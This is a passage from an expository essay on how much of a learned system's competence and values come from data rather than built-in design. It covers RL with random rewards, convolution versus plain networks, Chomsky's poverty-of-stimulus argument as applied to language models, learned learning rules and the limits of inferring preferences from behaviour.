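| Base model only | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | 52.8 |
| R-Zero, another self-play method without human questions | 53.7 |
| R-Few with 1% of the questions | 55.1 |
| R-Few with 5% of the questions | 56.7 |
| Training on the full dataset | 56.0 |

A few thousand human questions apparently helped R-Few considerably, but its lead over the other self-play methods does not come from them alone, because R-Few also selects problems of medium difficulty for training. Increasing the share of human questions from 1% to 5% better isolates their effect, and it added 1.6 points.

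### Many attempts at each problem

If a base model could already solve the problems that reinforcement learning seems to teach it to solve, most of the credit should go to pre-training. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Andrew Zhao, first author on *Absolute Zero*, was a co-author of the paper.

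Whether reinforcement learning appears to improve a model can depend on how many attempts the model gets. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of its attempts. Its accuracy with one attempt is 5%, but within 256 attempts it is almost certain to solve both. After reinforcement learning, it solves one problem in 80% of its attempts and never solves the other. Its accuracy with one attempt has risen to 40%, but it can now solve only one of the two problems, however many attempts it gets.

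Yue and colleagues tested Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. In another experiment, training raised accuracy with one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts.

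A model given many attempts can also guess the right answer by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model solved 25 of the hardest and produced at least one valid argument for 24 of them. The trained model also solved 25, with a valid argument for 23. Luck is a much less likely explanation in programming, because a program has to pass every test.

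The base models also showed some of the behaviour that made R1-Zero famous. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) describes R1-Zero's "Aha moment", when the model appeared to learn during training to reflect on its own work. Yue and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that such reflection comes from the base model, and they found long, reflective solutions among their own base model's attempts at hard AIME problems.

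A Qwen model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was allowed. A model of this size could therefore learn new ways of reasoning, but in this experiment it learned them from examples rather than from rewards.

Whether reinforcement learning adds competence depends on what competence means. A model that is right once in a hundred attempts is of little use to someone who cannot tell which attempt is right. If competence means succeeding in limited time, as in chess, reinforcement learning made these models more competent. But the base models needed at most about a thousand attempts to produce a correct solution, while typing at random would take an astronomical number. Most of the narrowing of the search therefore came from pre-training on human text, which AlphaGo Zero did not have.

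These experiments used fairly small models and short training runs, so they do not establish a general limit for reinforcement learning. When Yue and colleagues increased the number of attempts at each training problem from 8 to 32, the trained model's results with many attempts improved slightly, but the base model still overtook it. They left open whether much more training would reverse the result. Researchers also disagree about the conclusion. *G3PO* (2026) cites a 2026 paper by Wen and colleagues titled *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards implicitly incentivizes correct reasoning in base LLMs*.

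### Random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model learns from the reward itself. They trained the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five different rewards, keeping everything else the same. The table shows how much its accuracy rose with each reward on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
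|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the original model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

A coin toss contains no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the ability that this training brought out. By contrast, Llama models and OLMo models (from the Allen Institute for AI) mostly stayed at the same level or got worse when trained with random or wrong rewards.

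Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing Python code, which it cannot run, and that this helps to explain the difference. It did this in 65% of its answers before the extra training and in more than 90% afterwards, even with random rewards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it.

Those figures also show that the habit cannot be the whole explanation. They imply an overall accuracy of 49.4% when 65% of answers use code. If the model had used code in every answer, with the same accuracy as before on such answers, the total would have risen to 60.9%. That gain of 11.5 points is just over half of what random rewards produced.

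Random rewards can strengthen an existing tendency because of a detail in the learning rule, as Shao and colleagues explain in a later version of the paper. The rule stops rewarding a change once a word's probability has moved too far from its earlier level. Suppose the limit is 20% of that level in either direction. A word with a probability of 90% can fall to the lower limit of 72%, but it can never reach the upper limit of 108%. The rule therefore blocks some of the random decreases and none of the increases, so on average the likely word becomes more likely.

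Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which models received the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and had to complete it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of the problems, and a Llama model 3.8%. On a test free of such contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Shao and colleagues' results fit this explanation fairly well. On the 2024 AIME, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct ones 15.3. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions were newer than the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed scores by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

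Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that random rewards can help even where the model has not seen the test, so memorized tests may not explain all of the improvement. They found that the limit on probability changes makes a model more confident, but that confidence alone does not improve its answers. *Checking the Checkers* treats the dispute as unresolved, because the studies used different models, prompts and limits.

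Some of the reported gains may also reflect unfairly low starting scores. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the figures in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized results for the same models. They argue that a model trained to reason should at least beat its base model given a few worked examples in the prompt. This is reasonable, because Shao and colleagues themselves found Qwen2.5-Math very sensitive to the wording of its prompt. The 13.8-point gain from rewarding format alone also suggests that the original model lost many marks because of how it formatted its answers.

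*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to measure what a model can already do. In one experiment, two versions of an OLMo model trained on identical answers with identical random rewards, and one changed more than the other. In another, the input was a string of random tokens, and the results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came first. The rewards carried no information in either case, so the differences had to come from the model and the prompt.

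A similar run would be a useful control for Absolute Zero, whose largest gains were on Qwen models. Absolute Zero uses Python to check which answers are right. Replacing those checks with coin tosses, with the same base model and problems, would show how much of the gain depends on them.

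## Whether data and computation can replace built-in structure

Pre-training on human text gave base models most of the abilities that reinforcement learning later brought out. Successes like this suggest that built-in structure matters less as data and computation grow, which is one way to read Sutton's bitter lesson. Researchers can test this claim by training learners with different amounts of built-in structure on datasets of several sizes. If it is right, the performance gap between the learners should close as the datasets grow.

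### Convolutional networks and plain ones

Vision is the easiest place to start, because we can write down exactly what a convolutional network assumes. Suppose a picture has six pixels, x₁, x₂ and x₃ in the top row and x₄, x₅ and x₆ below them, and a layer has to turn them into two numbers. A convolutional layer with a filter of two by two pixels computes

y₁ = f₁x₁ + f₂x₂ + f₃x₄ + f₄x₅

y₂ = f₁x₂ + f₂x₃ + f₃x₅ + f₄x₆

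A plain multilayer network, or MLP, connects every unit to every pixel, so it would have 12 separate weights here. The convolutional layer has only four weights, uses each one twice, and fixes the other four connections at zero. *Scaling MLPs* (Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann, 2023) describes a convolutional layer as a special case of an MLP for this reason. An MLP could in principle learn the same weights, but it would have to learn from pictures the repeated weights and zeros that are built into the convolutional layer.

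The vision transformer falls between the two. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut each picture into square patches and let a transformer learn how the patches relate. Each patch had a position label, but at first the labels contained no information about which patches were neighbours. During training, nearby patches acquired similar labels, and a pattern of rows and columns appeared. Labels that described the two-dimensional layout from the start worked no better, so here the data fully replaced that piece of built-in structure.

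Dosovitskiy and colleagues also trained both kinds of network on random subsets of a collection of 303 million labelled photographs. With 9 million pictures, a vision transformer did much worse than a convolutional network that took slightly more computation to run. With 90 million or more, the transformer did better. Many researchers concluded that convolution helps a network trained on little data but limits one trained on a lot.

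The second half of that conclusion was probably wrong. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, point out that most such comparisons used old convolutional networks and gave the transformers far more computation. They trained a newer convolutional design on about 4 billion pictures, then tested it on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories. It reached 90.4% accuracy, while the best vision transformers reached 90.2% to 90.45% with similar or more computation. At this scale, convolution seems to make little difference.

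Smith and colleagues conclude that data and computation are the most important factors for any "sensibly designed" model. They use the phrase for a network that can represent complicated functions and that reliably passes corrections through all its layers during training. Researchers took decades to learn how to build such networks, so a sensible design includes a good deal of human work, though none of it is specific to pictures.

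### How far a plain network gets

Vision transformers still have some structure suited to images, since they divide each image into patches and process every patch with the same weights. An MLP has neither feature. Bachmann and colleagues trained MLPs on four datasets of small or downsized images, with and without pre-training on about 12 million other images. The table compares their accuracy with that of ResNet18, a small convolutional network, without pre-training.

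| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, no pre-training | 75.4% | 50.4% | 31.2% | 31.7% |
| MLP, pre-trained | 94.2% | 80.0% | 69.9% | 43.3% |
| ResNet18, no pre-training | 93.2% | 75.6% | 68.9% | 69.7% |

The MLP caught up with the convolutional network on three of the four collections after training on 12 million extra pictures. It remained far behind on ImageNet, perhaps partly because it used pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels while ResNet18 used them at their original size. Bachmann and colleagues thought an MLP might need billions of pictures to overtake convolutional networks, which was more than they had the resources to test.

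The MLP also benefited from design choices outside its architecture. During training, Bachmann and colleagues randomly flipped and cropped the pictures, because a cat is still a cat when it faces the other way or sits nearer the edge. This raised a smaller pre-trained MLP's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 43.0% to 76.4%. Much of the success that seems to come from data rather than design therefore depends on people's knowledge of pictures, which they put into the training examples instead of the layers. Similarly, DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero rotated and reflected positions.

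### Newer comparisons in vision

The broadest recent comparison supports the claim that gaps between architectures shrink. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) measured how well the activity inside each of more than 600 vision networks predicted brain recordings from people and macaques looking at the same pictures. After very little training, the architectures differed widely. CORnet-S, a convolutional network with feedback loops modelled on the brain's visual system, predicted the recordings well, while vision transformers lagged. With more training pictures, the gap narrowed, and some transformers overtook CORnet-S.

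However, matching a brain is different from naming what is in a picture. The match scores also levelled off for every kind of network, so they would have converged near that limit even if the networks still differed in other abilities.

A built-in assumption can still help a very large network when the task offers few examples, such as a few hundred medical scans, even if a billion photographs would make the assumption unnecessary. *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026) tests a method that builds information about the layout of pictures into vision transformers. The method brought only marginal gains when larger models were trained on all of ImageNet, but substantial gains when models with hundreds of millions of weights were adapted to a small dataset.

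Some reported advantages of an architecture come from differences in training. *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026) re-examines a large lead that convolutional networks had shown in identifying cells under a microscope. The lead disappeared under controlled conditions, although a convolutional network was still the best single pre-trained model.

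*Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) argues that if enough scale makes up for a poor inductive bias, today's models may have to be so large partly because their biases are poor. Small changes to a transformer's internal functions, chosen to suit each dataset, made it learn faster and generalize better. This suggests that better biases might reduce the scale needed, but the models tested were tiny compared with commercial ones, so the benefit may not hold at full size.

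The evidence from vision is therefore good evidence that data can replace one kind of built-in structure, the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. This pattern appears in nearly every photograph, so a network can learn it from enough of them. A network with the assumption built in needs fewer examples, but this advantage matters less when examples are plentiful.

### Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus

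Children learning to talk don't have unlimited examples. Chomsky's best-known argument for innate knowledge of language, the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, is that what children hear is too little to explain what they come to know. Dupre, in *Innateness and Language*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets it out in steps that amount to the following:

1. Children acquire a certain piece of grammatical knowledge.
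2. Their evidence consists of the utterances they hear, perhaps with information about the situation.
3. They have general learning abilities, such as finding statistical patterns.
4. Those abilities, applied to that evidence, are not enough to acquire the knowledge. Something innate must therefore contribute.
5. The innate contribution is specific to language.

It follows that children have innate equipment specific to language. Without the last premise, the argument would show only that children need something innate, which empiricists accept.

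Chomsky's standard example is how English speakers form questions. "The man is tall" becomes "Is the man tall?" A child could explain this by a rule that moves the first "is" to the front. But that rule turns "The man who is tall is in the room" into "Is the man who tall is in the room?", which no adult would accept. The correct rule moves the "is" of the main clause, so a speaker has to know how the words group into phrases to apply it. Chomsky claimed that people may live for years without hearing a question that distinguishes the two rules. He also thought that the rule about the first "is" is simpler, yet children do not make the mistake it would produce.

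Empiricists can attack any of the premises. Some dispute how rare the decisive questions are. Others could object to the claim about simplicity. Counting to the first "is" is easy for a learner that treats a sentence as a row of words, but the correct rule may be just as easy for one that has already learned to group words into phrases. The nativist can reply by asking how the learner came to use phrases, and the same argument then applies to that earlier step.

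Knowledge of what a language forbids is harder for the empiricist to explain. English speakers know that they cannot turn "Selim will sell his car and his bike" into the question "What will Selim sell and his bike?" Children mostly hear acceptable sentences, and nobody tells them that this one is impossible.

A general learner might still infer that a construction is ungrammatical from never hearing it. Suppose it expects a type of question, if grammatical, to make up one in every 10,000 questions. The chance of hearing no examples in 100,000 questions would then be about 0.0045%, so a learner that hears none can reasonably conclude that the type is ungrammatical. But this works only if the learner has thought of that type of question and has some idea how often it should occur. A child can learn almost nothing from the absence of a construction that would appear once in ten million questions.

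Dupre stresses that an empiricist must answer every version of the argument for nativism to refute it completely, because innate knowledge could explain one part of grammar even if children learn all the rest. The nativist would also need only some children to have acquired a rule without hearing the evidence for it.

### What language models show about the argument

Large language models produce grammatical English almost without fail, although nobody programmed them with rules of grammar. This refutes the extreme claim that no system could learn a language's grammar from text without such rules, but not Chomsky's argument, which is about learning from the amount of language a child hears. Dupre's companion article, *Innateness and (Large) Language Models* (2026), cites an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, while recent models learn from tens of trillions of tokens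 (words or pieces of words). At 5 million words a year, a child would need about two million years to hear 10 trillion words.

The BabyLM challenge limits entrants to 10 or 100 million tokens of training data. If we treat tokens as words, which is only roughly right, a child hears 10 million in about one and a half to five years, but takes at least 14 years to hear 100 million. Success at the larger limit is therefore weaker evidence of what a four-year-old could learn. Entrants have tried different learning methods, kinds of text and orders of training. Dupre reports that some linguistic abilities do not require enormous datasets, but considers the results preliminary and thinks both sides can take encouragement from them.

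A child-sized dataset could still include the decisive sentences. Warstadt and Bowman, whose 2022 analysis Dupre follows, recommend ablation experiments that remove them. Researchers could delete every question like "Is the man who is tall in the room?" from the training text, train a model on the rest, and test whether it gives correct questions of this kind a higher probability than incorrect ones. Success would undermine premise 4 for this rule, provided the model had no other advantage over a child.

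The architecture might itself be a built-in advantage. Researchers originally developed the transformer for language, and its attention mechanism relates words that are far apart, which is useful for the grammar of phrases. A transformer that learns the right rule for forming questions may therefore have started with a suitable bias, even though nobody programmed any grammar into it. In 2020, McCoy, Frank and Linzen found that several other kinds of network had no built-in preference for rules based on phrases. If a network like those learned the rule, that would be stronger evidence against nativism.

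A bias can also be in the starting weights, where it is harder to see. The networks that Cowsik and colleagues trained on random grammars, for instance, acquired a preference for nested structure before any training on English. This complicates the dispute, because we cannot identify everything a network starts with by listing its parts. Researchers could use this kind of early training to give otherwise identical networks different preferences, then train each on a child-sized amount of data to see which preferences are necessary.

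Most language models learn without sights and sounds, which puts them at a disadvantage compared with children. In 2024, Vong and colleagues trained a network on video from a camera that one child wore over about a year and a half, and on the speech the child heard. The network learned to match words such as "ball" with new pictures about as well as a leading image classifier trained on far more data. This is evidence that ordinary experience contains more usable information about what nouns mean than some nativists thought, but the experiment did not test grammar.

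Dupre adds the stricter requirement that a model learn the same rules that people use, not merely give the same answers, because the argument is about what speakers know. Researchers can look for such rules by training a second program to read grammatical information from a model's internal activity. They can then change that activity and check whether the model's answers change as predicted.

This requirement seems too strict for some purposes. If a general learner with a child's data reliably distinguished grammatical questions from ungrammatical ones, including in unfamiliar sentences, it would be hard to argue that the data were insufficient for that ability. The nativist could still say that children learn it differently, but would need separate evidence, such as the kinds of mistakes children make while learning. Failure would be just as inconclusive, because a child may have better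 general learning abilities than a transformer.

### Impossible languages

Linguists also compare the biases of people and machines using simple rules that no known human language has, such as forming a question by reversing the order of all the words. Moro, Greco and Cappa argued in 2023 that people cannot naturally learn languages with such rules, while language models can learn languages with or without them. If so, the models would lack whatever limits human languages, and we could infer little from their success with English about how children learn it.

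Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues challenged this in 2024 by training language models on natural and unnatural languages. The models learned languages that follow the known patterns more easily than ones that reversed sentences or moved every even-numbered word to the front. But the models may still have been able to learn the unnatural languages, whereas Moro and his co-authors claim that people cannot.

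Dupre points out that the models' preference for human-like languages is awkward for empiricists. It suggests that the models resemble people, as empiricists would like, but if it reflects an innate bias toward language, the models' success cannot count against nativism. The models could resemble people without such a bias if the preference comes from something general. For example, a network that finds it easier to use nearby information would have trouble with a rule that separates symbols that belong together, whether they stood for English words or musical notes. Dupre leaves open whether the preference is general. Testing the same networks on sequences unrelated to language would help to decide.

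### A learning rule that people did not write

In all these experiments, people chose the network's learning rule. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) noted that researchers had found such rules by hand over many years. In that paper, Junhyuk Oh, Matteo Hessel and colleagues tried to have a system discover one from data. In 2025, Oh and colleagues, including David Silver, published a more powerful version, called DiscoRL, in *Nature*.

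Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, explains how the method works. A network called the teacher observes what an agent did, what reward it received and what it predicted. The teacher then sets targets for the agent's next move probabilities and predictions, and the agent adjusts its weights toward those targets. In simplified form, with θ for the agent's weights and η for the teacher's, the two steps are

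θ′ = θ − a × (gradient of the agent's distance from the targets that η sets)

η′ = η + b × (gradient, with respect to η, of the reward that θ′ earns)

The constants a and b set the size of the steps. Suppose an agent jumps half the time, and the teacher sets a target of 70%. The agent moves part of the way, perhaps to 55%, and keeps playing. The system then calculates whether a slightly higher or lower target would have led to more reward, and adjusts the teacher accordingly. Many agents learn different games in parallel, and new agents replace them after a limited lifetime. The teacher therefore needs a rule that works for both new and experienced agents in many situations.

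The released version, Disco103, learned its rule from agents playing 103 games, using 2,048 of Google's TPU cores for 60 hours. Its weights then stayed fixed while new agents used it to learn. According to *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), on Atari games and two other standard benchmarks, Procgen and Crafter, it matched or surpassed rules designed by people. Experience can therefore supply the learning rule, which even most tabula rasa learners get from their designers.

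People still designed the 103 games and their rewards, the networks of the agents and the teacher, and the information that passes between them, and they chose the agents' lifetimes. The teacher learned by gradient descent, a rule that people wrote, so the hand-made learning rule now trained the teacher instead of the agents.

Gaspard tested whether the human-designed games were necessary by replacing them with 16 games whose rules came from neural networks with random weights. Each game rewarded an agent partly for following a random strategy and partly for reaching states that another random network scored highly. The table gives average scores for new agents on six human-designed games. The last column shows DQN, the human-designed method behind DeepMind's 2015 Atari learner.

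| Game | Untrained teacher | Random games (GREMLIN) | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

A rule learned from random games did better than an untrained teacher on all six Atari games, but worse than DQN on each. Disco103 did better than DQN on only two. The conditions were unfavourable to Disco103 because Gaspard's agents had small networks, read the Atari console's memory instead of the screen, and trained for far fewer steps than the agents in the original project.

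The comparison does not show that human-designed games are better material for discovering a rule, because Disco103 also had far more computation and Gaspard ran the discovery process only once. Human design also shaped the random games. Gaspard kept only those in which a version of DQN could learn to beat simple patterns of moves, so a method invented by people helped select the games used to discover the new rule.

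A learning rule that is itself learned is hard to classify on Marcus's checklist. It is an innate algorithm for each new agent, because the agent has it before playing its first game, but the system as a whole acquired it through experience. Keeping these two levels separate avoids the confusion that Marcus saw in calling evolution a form of learning. The designers supplied less of the agent's learning rule but more of the machinery for finding one.

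### Algorithms that matter more at larger scale

Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the Claude developer Anthropic, suggests in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that human design has not become less important, even though companies that build language models have enormously increased data and computation. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Kaplan said algorithmic progress has been so rapid in recent years that it has dominated the growth in what models can do.

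Kaplan's evidence includes the computation used to train Anthropic's own models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports, and some of these set new performance records. Kaplan still considers computation perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because laboratories need it for experiments, generating data and reinforcement learning. The operation count for a training run excludes the experiments that led to its design. Computation can therefore contribute to a model by helping people find a better method, as well as by training it for longer.

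Three Claude models show how much can change after pre-training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text with almost the same error at the end of pre-training, yet they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's combined index of abilities. Kaplan attributes such gains mainly to reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of environments for this training, each with tasks and a reward, so the later models may have improved through the kind of experience that people had arranged.

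The term "algorithmic progress" often covers better data as well as better model designs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the two effects by training small language models with public designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. The newer text reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, while the newer designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Text can be improved by selection as well as by quantity. The 2019 collection used web pages that enough Reddit users had approved, and some recent ones rely on a program that predicts which pages will improve a model, so people, or programs they built, decided what the learner would experience.

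This is also one of the few cases in which dividing the credit between design and data makes some sense. Adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores, so the two hardly interacted. Lewontin allowed that an analysis of causes can work when effects are additive. But the division holds only for the designs, texts and small models that Patel and Han tested, and they warn that it may be misleading for large models. A large model has more capacity for mediocre text. Many design improvements were also valuable because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that experiments on small models cannot measure.

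Some designs become more useful as scale increases. The transformer replaced the LSTM, an older network that reads text one word at a time, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that the transformer's advantage grows with model size. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. Dividing a network into parts that specialize in different inputs might save only about 10% of the computation in a small training run, but 75% in one 100,000 times larger.

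These results show that scale does not make all built-in structure unimportant. An assumption about the data, such as the one in convolution, becomes less valuable when a network has enough examples to learn it, but a method for using more data and computation becomes more valuable as they increase. Sutton's bitter lesson allows for this, since he wanted designers to work on methods that improve with computation. The finding that language models need few built-in facts about language is therefore no reason to think they need little design.

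Designers deserve the same kind of credit for better general algorithms as for AlphaGo Zero's training method. A model's competence can depend heavily on these algorithms, even though they contain no knowledge of French, chemistry or chess and their designers don't know most of what the model will learn.

AI systems may one day invent built-in structure too. Kaplan proposes that laboratories track how much AI speeds up AI research and how much of the work still involves humans. If a language model finds the next improvement to the transformer, its successor will start with a structure that no person designed. But the model that found it will have learned from human text and from rewards that people chose.

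## Whether values could come from data alone

People choose much of the data a language model learns from, so they also influence what it comes to value. The claim that a trained system's values come from its data and not from built-in biases is ambiguous, because it treats data as separate from design even though people design much of the data.

### Three origins of a value

Suppose a chatbot admits its mistakes even when the user hasn't noticed them. It might have learned this from novels and forum posts in which people respect those who own up. These texts are data found in the world, written without the aim of shaping a machine. The company that makes the chatbot might instead have written thousands of conversations in which an assistant corrects itself, and trained the model on them. These are also data, but written for the purpose. Or the company might have given the model a higher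 reward whenever it admitted a mistake. That is an engineered bias, as are the architecture and the training procedure.

The finished chatbot could behave the same way in all three cases. If it learned from the company's conversations, its honesty came from data and was also designed by somebody.

Filtering blurs the boundary between found and designed data. A company that removes abusive pages from a collection of web text writes nothing itself, but it changes what the model reads about how people treat each other. A value can also have more than one origin, as when rewards strengthen a habit that a model picked up in pre-training. Even then, we can ask what change would produce a different value. If a chatbot would hide its mistakes after training on conversations in which an assistant hides them, the content of the conversations matters, even if other factors do too.

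Similarly, the philosopher Kim Sterelny argues that adults support children's moral development by organizing the environment in which they learn. A girl who learns to share by playing with others has learned from experience, but her parents may have invited the playmates, put out one toy for two children and praised her for taking turns.

### One choice with three explanations

Instead of writing down values themselves, designers can have a machine try to infer them by watching people. This is called inverse reinforcement learning because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, starting with behaviour and looking for the preferences behind it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot determine those preferences, however much of it the machine observes.

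They describe a person with two unknowns. The first is R, which gives every action in every situation a score between −1 and 1 according to how much the person wants it. The second is the planner, p, which turns these preferences into actions and includes all the person's good sense, biases and blunders. Together they produce the policy, π, which is what the person does in each situation:

p(R) = π

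Even an observer who knows π perfectly has one equation and two unknowns. For example, if Nora always chooses tea over coffee, at least three explanations fit her behavior.

| Explanation | Score for tea | Score for coffee | How Nora chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, prefers tea | 1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the higher score |
| Anti-rational, prefers coffee | −1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the lower score |
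| No preferences | 0 | 0 | Takes tea whatever the scores are |

Nora's choices don't rule out the anti-rational explanation, absurd as it sounds. Watching her choose meals or holidays wouldn't help, because we can extend all three explanations to cover any further choice. This makes the problem worse than other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. Some of those are harmless. Doubling all of Nora's scores, for example, changes none of her choices, so the observer can use either version. Others disappear if the observer can watch a perfectly rational person in enough different environments.

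A machine that only copies Nora will serve her tea however it explains her behavior. But a major reason to infer preferences is to satisfy them better than the person does, and a machine that tries to do this for Nora will bring her coffee if it believes she is anti-rational. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier result about regret, the difference between the best achievable score and the score a machine gets. Whatever the machine does, some possible preferences would make its regret at least half the worst possible regret.

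### Why a preference for simplicity is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations is not enough to infer people's values from their behavior, if "simple" means having a short description (low Kolmogorov complexity). This holds even though liking tea seems a simpler explanation for choosing tea than liking coffee and always choosing wrongly. Simplicity is more helpful with Wolpert's theorem about learning methods, which matters much less in practice if we expect real problems to have simple solutions.

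Anyone who has an explanation can recover Nora's policy in one short step, by applying the planner to the preferences. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the policy itself:

K(p, R) ≥ K(π) − c

Here c is a small constant. We can also build all three explanations from the policy by adding a line or two of code. For the rational Nora, the added code gives a score of 1 to whatever the policy would do and 0 to everything else. For the Nora without preferences, it sets every score to 0 and has the planner follow the policy whatever the scores are. All three explanations are therefore about as short as any explanation can be.

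A sensible account of a real person is probably longer. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account that separates such biases from genuine tastes has to specify how strong each bias is. People from different cultures, or the same person on different days, may also draw the line between bias and taste differently.

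The claim about length is a conjecture, because nobody has formally defined a sensible account. It also depends on the choice of programming language, as Kolmogorov complexity always does. But a weaker result is enough to cause the problem. If we reverse all the preferences and the planner in any account of a person, we get an opposite account that predicts the same behaviour and takes only a few more symbols to write. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell which of the two is right. Measures that also count computation time don't seem to help either.

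### The assumptions that settle it, and who supplies them

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing ingredient normative assumptions. These are beliefs about what people are likely to want and about what counts as a roughly rational choice. A common one is that people are noisily rational, which means that they choose better options more often but not always:

P(action) ∝ exp(value of the action to the person)

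If Nora takes tea nine times out of ten, this formula puts tea ln 9, or about 2.2 units, above coffee. The assumption rules out both the anti-rational Nora and the one without preferences. But it treats mistakes as random, and many are not. A man who wants to give up smoking but lights a cigarette every morning will look like someone who would rather smoke. An observer who assumes that people give too much weight to the near future could interpret him correctly, but would have to get that assumption from somewhere other than his behaviour.

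Advertising raises the same difficulty. If a manipulative advertisement leads people to buy a product, a system that assumes people are always rational will conclude that they wanted it, while one that assumes manipulation can override their judgment may conclude that they didn't. Every purchase is consistent with both conclusions.

Looking at how a decision was made can help reveal the values behind it. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a strong hand that only four tens could beat. Her opponent, Bob, has been betting as though he has them, and Alice calls. She may want his money and judge from the cards that he is unlikely to have four tens. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and take his confidence as a sign that he will win. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's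 manner. But this works only if we know what the parts of the program represent, and the weights of a neural network are not labelled with what they represent.

People interpret each other all the time, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour. Programmers can write such assumptions into a machine's model of a person. A language model could also learn them from human text, which is full of remarks like "she wanted to stop but couldn't". The assumptions would then come from data, but the data would already contain people's interpretations of behaviour.

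The theorem concerns how an observer infers values, not how a learner acquires them. A child may pick up her parents' tastes by imitation without working out what they are, and a network trained on data might do the same. But anyone who tries to identify the network's values from its answers alone will face the same problem as Nora's observer.

### The moral version of Chomsky's argument

If people share assumptions about each other that observation could not have taught them, some of those assumptions may be innate. Moral nativists make a similar claim about right and wrong. Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008), in *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy*, propose that everyone is born with a moral faculty, which judges actions by their causes and consequences much as Chomsky's language faculty judges sentences. They distinguish operative knowledge, which people use, from expressed knowledge, which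 people can state. A baseball player can run to the spot where a ball will land without being able to describe its path mathematically. Similarly, people often feel sure that an action is wrong but cannot give a good reason.

Dwyer (2008) adds in *Mind Your Morals* that children become capable of moral judgment whether or not they get much explicit instruction or grow up in a religious culture. Their surroundings influence what they judge wrong but, in her view, do not explain why they make moral judgments at all.

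Dwyer's best-known argument, from 1999, follows Chomsky's reasoning that children know more about grammar than they could have learned from what they hear. Between the ages of two and three, children begin to treat moral rules, such as not hitting, differently from conventions, such as not wearing pyjamas to school. Parents don't explain the difference, and they punish both kinds of offence. They also bring up their children in very different ways, yet children everywhere seem to make the same distinction. She concludes that children have an innate capacity for it.

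Prinz (2007), in *Is Morality Innate?*, replies that children get plenty of evidence of the difference between moral rules and conventions. Studies found that parents tend to enforce moral rules by asserting their power and appealing to rights, but explain conventions in terms of social order. Other children may laugh at a child who comes to school in pyjamas, but they get angry with one who starts fights. A nativist could object that a child who learns not to bully has not learned that it is wrong to be an axe murderer. Prinz answers that adults tell children not to harm others, a general rule that covers axe murder.

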